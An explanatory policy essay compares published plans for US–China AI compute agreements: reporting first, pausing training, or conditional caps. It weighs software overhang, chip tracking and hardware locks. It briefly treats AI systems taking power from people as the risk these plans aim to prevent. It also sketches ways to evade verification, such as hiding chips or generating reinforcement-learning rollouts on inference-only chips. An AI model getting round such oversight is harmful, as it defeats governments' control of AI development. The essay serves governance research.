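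Monitoring declared chips is therefore likely to get easier while finding hidden ones gets harder. If serious work began now and took the five years that Harack and colleagues suggest, inspectors would be much better at checking what declared chips were doing. Over the same period, at the nine-month rate, algorithms would improve about a hundredfold, so a capability that now requires a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents would require one of about 100. Satellites would be of little use against a facility that small, and whistleblowers would be less likely because it would employ few people.

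## Should an AI compute agreement begin with reporting or with a cap?

Waiting to set a limit would give inspectors better tools but make hidden chips harder to find. The plans for AI agreements published in 2025 and 2026 give these effects different weight. Some would start with reports, some with an immediate halt, and some with a limit that takes effect only if AI becomes dangerous enough.

### Plans that start with reports

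Under the plan Dean and Larsen published in November 2026, AI companies would first release audited accounts of how they use their chips, then cap the share that goes into making models more capable, perhaps at 15 per cent. A company could adopt the cap by itself, and Dean and Larsen hope its rivals would follow once they could check that it was complying. A government could also require the cap, and write the rule faster if companies had already tested the accounts.

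Dean and Larsen seem to want a short reporting phase, since their estimates assume a cap starting in January 2027, less than two months after they published the plan. They expect the plan to produce a one-year delay, which they think would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking power from people. They therefore think governments should use that year to agree on something more durable.

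The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is far stricter and would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, possibly for decades. But an appendix describes a gradual route to the ban that also starts with reporting.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, start tracking chips and declare some of the results |
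| 2 | Exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | Negotiate the ban and test ways of checking how chips are used |
| 4 | Put the full treaty into effect |

Two later stages cover preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as a hypothetical scenario with no dates, not as a recommendation. They include it because governments could act before they were willing to accept a ban, and because earlier arms control agreements developed in a similar way. The second reason is only partly right. European governments took 17 years to move from giving notice of military exercises to limiting them, but SALT I and the INF Treaty set limits without a period of reporting first.

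### Plans that start with a halt

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could start with a temporary domestic pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce the pause, it could require companies to use all their computing power for *inference* (running finished models) for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues think the government could do this now with almost no preparation.

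The pause would last only until better rules were ready. One option would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results of that research. Auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety, because a company gains little from an advance it must share with competitors. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training.

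The final step would be a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors judging the level of risk. Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, below 1 per cent a month. A company that stayed just under that ceiling would still run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk ceiling the best system in principle but the hardest to run well.

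Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), puts a declaration and a halt close together. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its year-by-year scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs. Training resumes after a long negotiation, provided the leading companies publish their algorithms and give access to their models.

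Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two countries would jointly supervise the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centres that both could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Later the two governments would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount.

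With this order, states would disclose relatively little information before the halt and much more after it. Each government would start by revealing where its chips are, and its companies would open up their research only after the other country had stopped training too. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, states should find that easier to accept than full disclosure at the start.

But the plan says little about how the two governments would decide which training to allow once the pause ended. A government that expected to lose disputes over this might refuse the pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* also doubts that the plan is politically realistic, and compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest and greed.

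### Limits that wait for a trigger

Governments could instead agree now on a limit that takes effect only under certain conditions. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would place training above a compute threshold under strict oversight. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if audits found the risks unacceptable.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applies a similar idea to the automation of AI research. The government would specify in advance which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making automation safer.

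Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe how the US government could prepare, beginning with more transparency about automated research. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they favour steps that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never came. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, which could make reporting between the two governments harder, because China would have little reason to disclose much to a rival trying to widen the gap.

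A conditional limit is easier to accept because it restricts the parties little until something triggers it. But someone has to notice when AI reaches the threshold. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers have no reliable way to predict when models will develop dangerous capabilities, so the limit might take effect too late. A company that expects a bad test result to stop its work also has a reason to test less thoroughly, much as a state that expects a common ceiling has a reason to hide missiles.

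| Proposal | First step | What follows | What starts the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen | Audited reports of compute use | 15% cap on capabilities work | A company's choice or a new regulation |
| Scher and colleagues, appendix | Declarations, then notice of large training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Political will |
| Lifland and colleagues | Temporary pause in the United States | Minimum shares for customers and safety, or a delay on using new models for research, then a ceiling on risk | Better rules are ready |
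| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Declaration of chips and a pause in training | Training under shared rules and open research | The end of negotiations |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Oversight of large training runs | Pause | Auditors find unacceptable risk |
| Fist and colleagues | Transparency and other preparation | Incentives to leave the riskiest research | AI research crosses a danger threshold |

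Researchers at the AI Futures Project appear in the table three times, with different first steps. Much of the difference comes from who would act. In August they were considering what the American government could order, and a government with courts and police can begin with a halt. Companies could start the November plan by themselves, but a company that stopped training alone would fall behind its rivals, while reporting would set it back much less.

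### The case for reporting first

Nearly every limit on AI development requires someone to know how companies use their chips. Lifland gives the example of a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model. An auditor would have to check that none of the company's internal computing power was running the model, and that the company was not getting the same research done through the version it sold to customers or through another company's model. Even a rule that only required software to monitor AI systems could fail if the company switched the software off on chips the auditor didn't know about.

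Lifland thinks the main exception is an order to shut the chips down completely. For anything milder, the accounts would be useful whichever limit governments chose, so companies could start on them while governments were still arguing about the limit. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* adds that transparency would help later with writing nuanced safety rules during a slowdown.

Advocates of an early cap can accept all this and still reject a separate reporting phase. Lifland shows that a cap needs accounts once it is in force, but not that the accounts have to come first. The parties to the INF Treaty agreed on a ban and exchanged their missile lists when they signed it. Supporters of a separate reporting phase have to show that companies and auditors need practice first.

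The case for starting with reporting is reasonable, because no auditor has yet checked compute accounts of this kind at a large AI company. If the company put computing jobs in the wrong category during a reporting trial, it could simply correct them, whereas under a cap the same mistakes could start a dispute over whether it had broken the limit.

A trial without a limit would reveal less about cheating, but auditors could partly make up for this by hiring a team to hide computing power from them. If the auditors missed a tenth of a company's chips in such a test, governments would know not to rely on the audits to enforce a tight cap.

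Reporting is also politically easier than a cap. The US–China summit of September 2026 produced a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, in The Business Times, notes that export controls on advanced chips were not on the agenda. The article argues that the two governments can trade tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both see it as deciding their relative power. If that is right, they can agree to notify each other even if they would reject a cap.

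The cost at home might be modest too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's duties with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register with the government and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. The author guesses that similar rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, though he admits that he doesn't know. The comparison works less well for a treaty than for domestic regulation, because American companies are used to American inspectors, while Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would raise fears of espionage.

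Supporters of an early cap would reply that reporting is easy to agree to because it restrains nobody. By Kydd's reasoning, a government that agrees to report therefore reveals little about whether it would accept a limit.

### The case for a cap first

AI may change too much during the years it can take to negotiate a first treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop training before anyone makes a dangerous model, because otherwise they would have to control the use of existing models as well as training. A finished model is a computer file, and anyone who gets a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Companies can keep creating such files during a reporting phase. A state can dismantle the extra missiles it built during long negotiations, but it would struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

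Scher and colleagues also think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but that states may build them as they come to see AI as a matter of military power. If so, an early search for chips would be easier than a later one.

Those who prefer to start with reporting can answer that governments don't yet have the tools to check a cap. David (in Somerville), a forum writer who says he is not an expert, makes this point in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). He argues that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres turn back on. A shutdown would be easy to check, but it would cut off everyone who uses AI for ordinary work, and few governments would accept that without clear evidence of danger.

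The all-inference rule that Lifland and colleagues suggest would avoid a shutdown. Companies would keep serving customers, and auditors would mainly have to check that the chips were used for nothing else. But the plan assumes auditors have extensive access to the companies, which the American government could insist on at home but not in China. A halt is therefore easier to start inside one country than between rivals.

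If only one country halted, its rival could catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to steal and weaker models to *distil* (use as a source of training data for their own). That would help, but perhaps not for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. A US–Chinese agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before a company in another country caught up.

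Starting with reports is also politically risky because governments may never go further. No ceiling followed the missile-launch notices of 1988 or the UN arms register. Governments under pressure to act can point to a reporting law, and legislators may then move on to other issues. Companies that accepted reporting as an alternative to limits would also have reason to argue that reporting is enough.

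The reply is that reporting may have been all that was politically possible in those cases. Dean and Larsen also expect disclosures to create pressure, because the public would see what share of its computing power each company used to make AI more capable. If one company cut its share from 66 per cent to 20, its competitors would have to explain why they hadn't done the same. That could happen, but no AI company has yet published audited figures of this kind, so nobody knows how customers or voters would react.

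### Software overhang

The simplest cap would forbid training runs above a certain size and restrict nothing else. Lifland objects that researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and the improvements would pile up unused. He calls the result a *software overhang*.

Suppose governments stop all large training runs for two years, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. After the pause, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP before it. People would get that whole improvement at once. Without the pause, companies would have released several models over those two years, each somewhat better than the last, and people could have noticed problems along the way.

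The stored methods could also leak. A company outside the agreement, or a government that had decided to break it, could steal two years of research and use it immediately. The countries that kept the agreement would have paid for the research without benefiting from it.

This matters for the order of steps because a cap on single training runs requires less reporting than a limit on research. To slow the research as well, governments could limit the computing power that companies use for experiments, but auditors would then need detailed accounts of what each job was for. Governments could also follow Scher and colleagues and prohibit the research itself. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect forbidden work. The all-inference rule would be a cruder solution, since it would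 leave no chips for experiments.

The size of the overhang would depend on how much computing power researchers need to find better algorithms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, many improvements are useful only in very large models. Researchers could not test these properly during a pause, so the overhang would be smaller than ninefold. But small teams can still make large discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

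Another participant in the same discussion feared that researchers would eventually publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict what they could share, with Chinese officials working in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. But a critic pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such method and could use it in secret. The more detail the two countries exchange about research, the more they risk spreading the methods they want to control, a drawback that reports of chips and hours don't have.

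### What two years of reporting would cost

Suppose the United States and China agree to begin exchanging reports in January 2027 and to begin limits in January 2029. When reporting begins, a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with some dangerous capability. If that requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the limits begin.

The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Their central estimate was that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, slightly slower than a threefold reduction each year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range, and its last column shows how many H100-equivalents, running at half their peak speed, could finish the training in 12 days. At the start of 2027, that would take about 10,000.

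| Time for the requirement to halve | Fall in one year | FLOP needed in January 2029 | H100-equivalents for a 12-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²³ | 360 |

Even at the slowest rate, the facility needed to reach the capability would shrink from one that satellites could reliably find in 2027 to one they would probably miss two years later. At the fastest rate, a developer could reach the capability within the strictest proposed ceiling. The true rate may lie towards the fast end, because Ho and colleagues used data that ended in 2023, before AI systems could do much of the work of AI research.

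The draft treaty's ceiling also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could legally match DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted computation, after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a developer could do with 10²² FLOP, the level at which the treaty's monitoring starts, what once took 10²⁴ FLOP.

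Reporting first causes only part of this problem. Algorithms would also improve if governments imposed a cap on the first day, unless the cap slowed research too, which is why Scher and colleagues would ban research. A comparison of the two orders should count against reporting first only what an early cap would have prevented.

If an agreement begins with reporting and adds a training cap later, the delay matters mainly because companies can keep training large models in the meantime. A company with a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. By January 2029, the largest companies could have trained many models far above any ceiling then under discussion. Governments would have to either let them keep using those models or impose the more intrusive controls on use that Scher and colleagues hope to avoid.

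Chips would also spread during the two years, but inspectors could track the new ones if the reporting agreement covered chip factories as well as training runs.

Two years might also be enough to make a cap enforceable. That would allow time for Plan A's monitoring technology, which is estimated to take one or two years, but not for the five years of serious work that Harack and colleagues expect. A government that believes the longer estimate would expect to end the reporting phase with weaker tools than it needs and a harder search ahead.

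A halt also becomes less secure the longer it lasts. Astral Codex Ten's introduction gives several reasons why Plan A would resume training within a decade or two, including that treaties tend to collapse eventually and that better chips and algorithms would one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project also estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

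That is a less demanding test than a training cap. If the world has 20.2 million chips, each about as powerful as an H100, 1.5 per cent is about 300,000, which together could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under six weeks. So the same hidden stock might be tolerable under Plan A, which depends on the honest countries staying far ahead of any secret project, but would be enough to break even the loosest ceiling on individual training runs.

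### Building the limit into the chips

Some proposals would reduce the need for reports by building the limit into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention two. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. Or manufacturers could lock new chips so that they stopped working without regular approval from several governments. If a country left the agreement, the others would withhold approval and its chips would shut down.

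Plan A applies the same idea to where data centres are built. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy the chips in its data centres before its rival could seize them. This is meant to stop either country from using the agreement to build up computing power and then racing ahead.

A government that accepted such a system would give its rival a way to damage the country's economy. The rival might use it in an unrelated quarrel over trade or Taiwan. That is a bigger commitment than a report or an ordinary cap, so it is an unlikely first step.

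A milder option would allow chips to run finished models but not to train new ones. According to the summary of Plan A, the pause would probably rely on a check of this kind. Governments wouldn't have to agree on a FLOP figure, and businesses could keep using existing AI. But training can also involve running models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and then learns from the attempts that went well. Making the attempts is inference, and Dean and Larsen count it that way. A developer could therefore produce much of its training material on chips that were only allowed to run models, then do the learning step on hidden chips.

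None of these methods removes the need for an initial count of chips. Factories can build locks into new chips, but someone has to find the millions already in use. Scher and colleagues note that owners could avoid a software lock on existing chips by not installing the update. Inspectors would have to know where those chips were to check whether the update had been installed.

### Setting the date of the cap in advance

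Governments worried that reporting would never lead to a cap could write the cap and its starting date into the first agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention did roughly this, requiring early declarations and setting a much later deadline for destroying the weapons. An AI agreement could require declarations at once and start a cap a year later, without another round of negotiations. Either side could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly instead of letting the talks drag on.

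With a known date, each government could tell from the start which chips were worth hiding. Companies would also hurry to finish their largest training runs before the deadline, so the agreement could briefly speed up the development it was supposed to slow.

The parties could reduce the rush by freezing training at the size of the largest run already completed. SALT I froze missile silos without an agreed total, and an AI freeze could likewise begin before anyone had a full count of chips. But satellites can't measure the size of a training run the way they could detect a new silo. Until inspectors had access to the data centres, each government would have to rely on its intelligence services or take the other's word.
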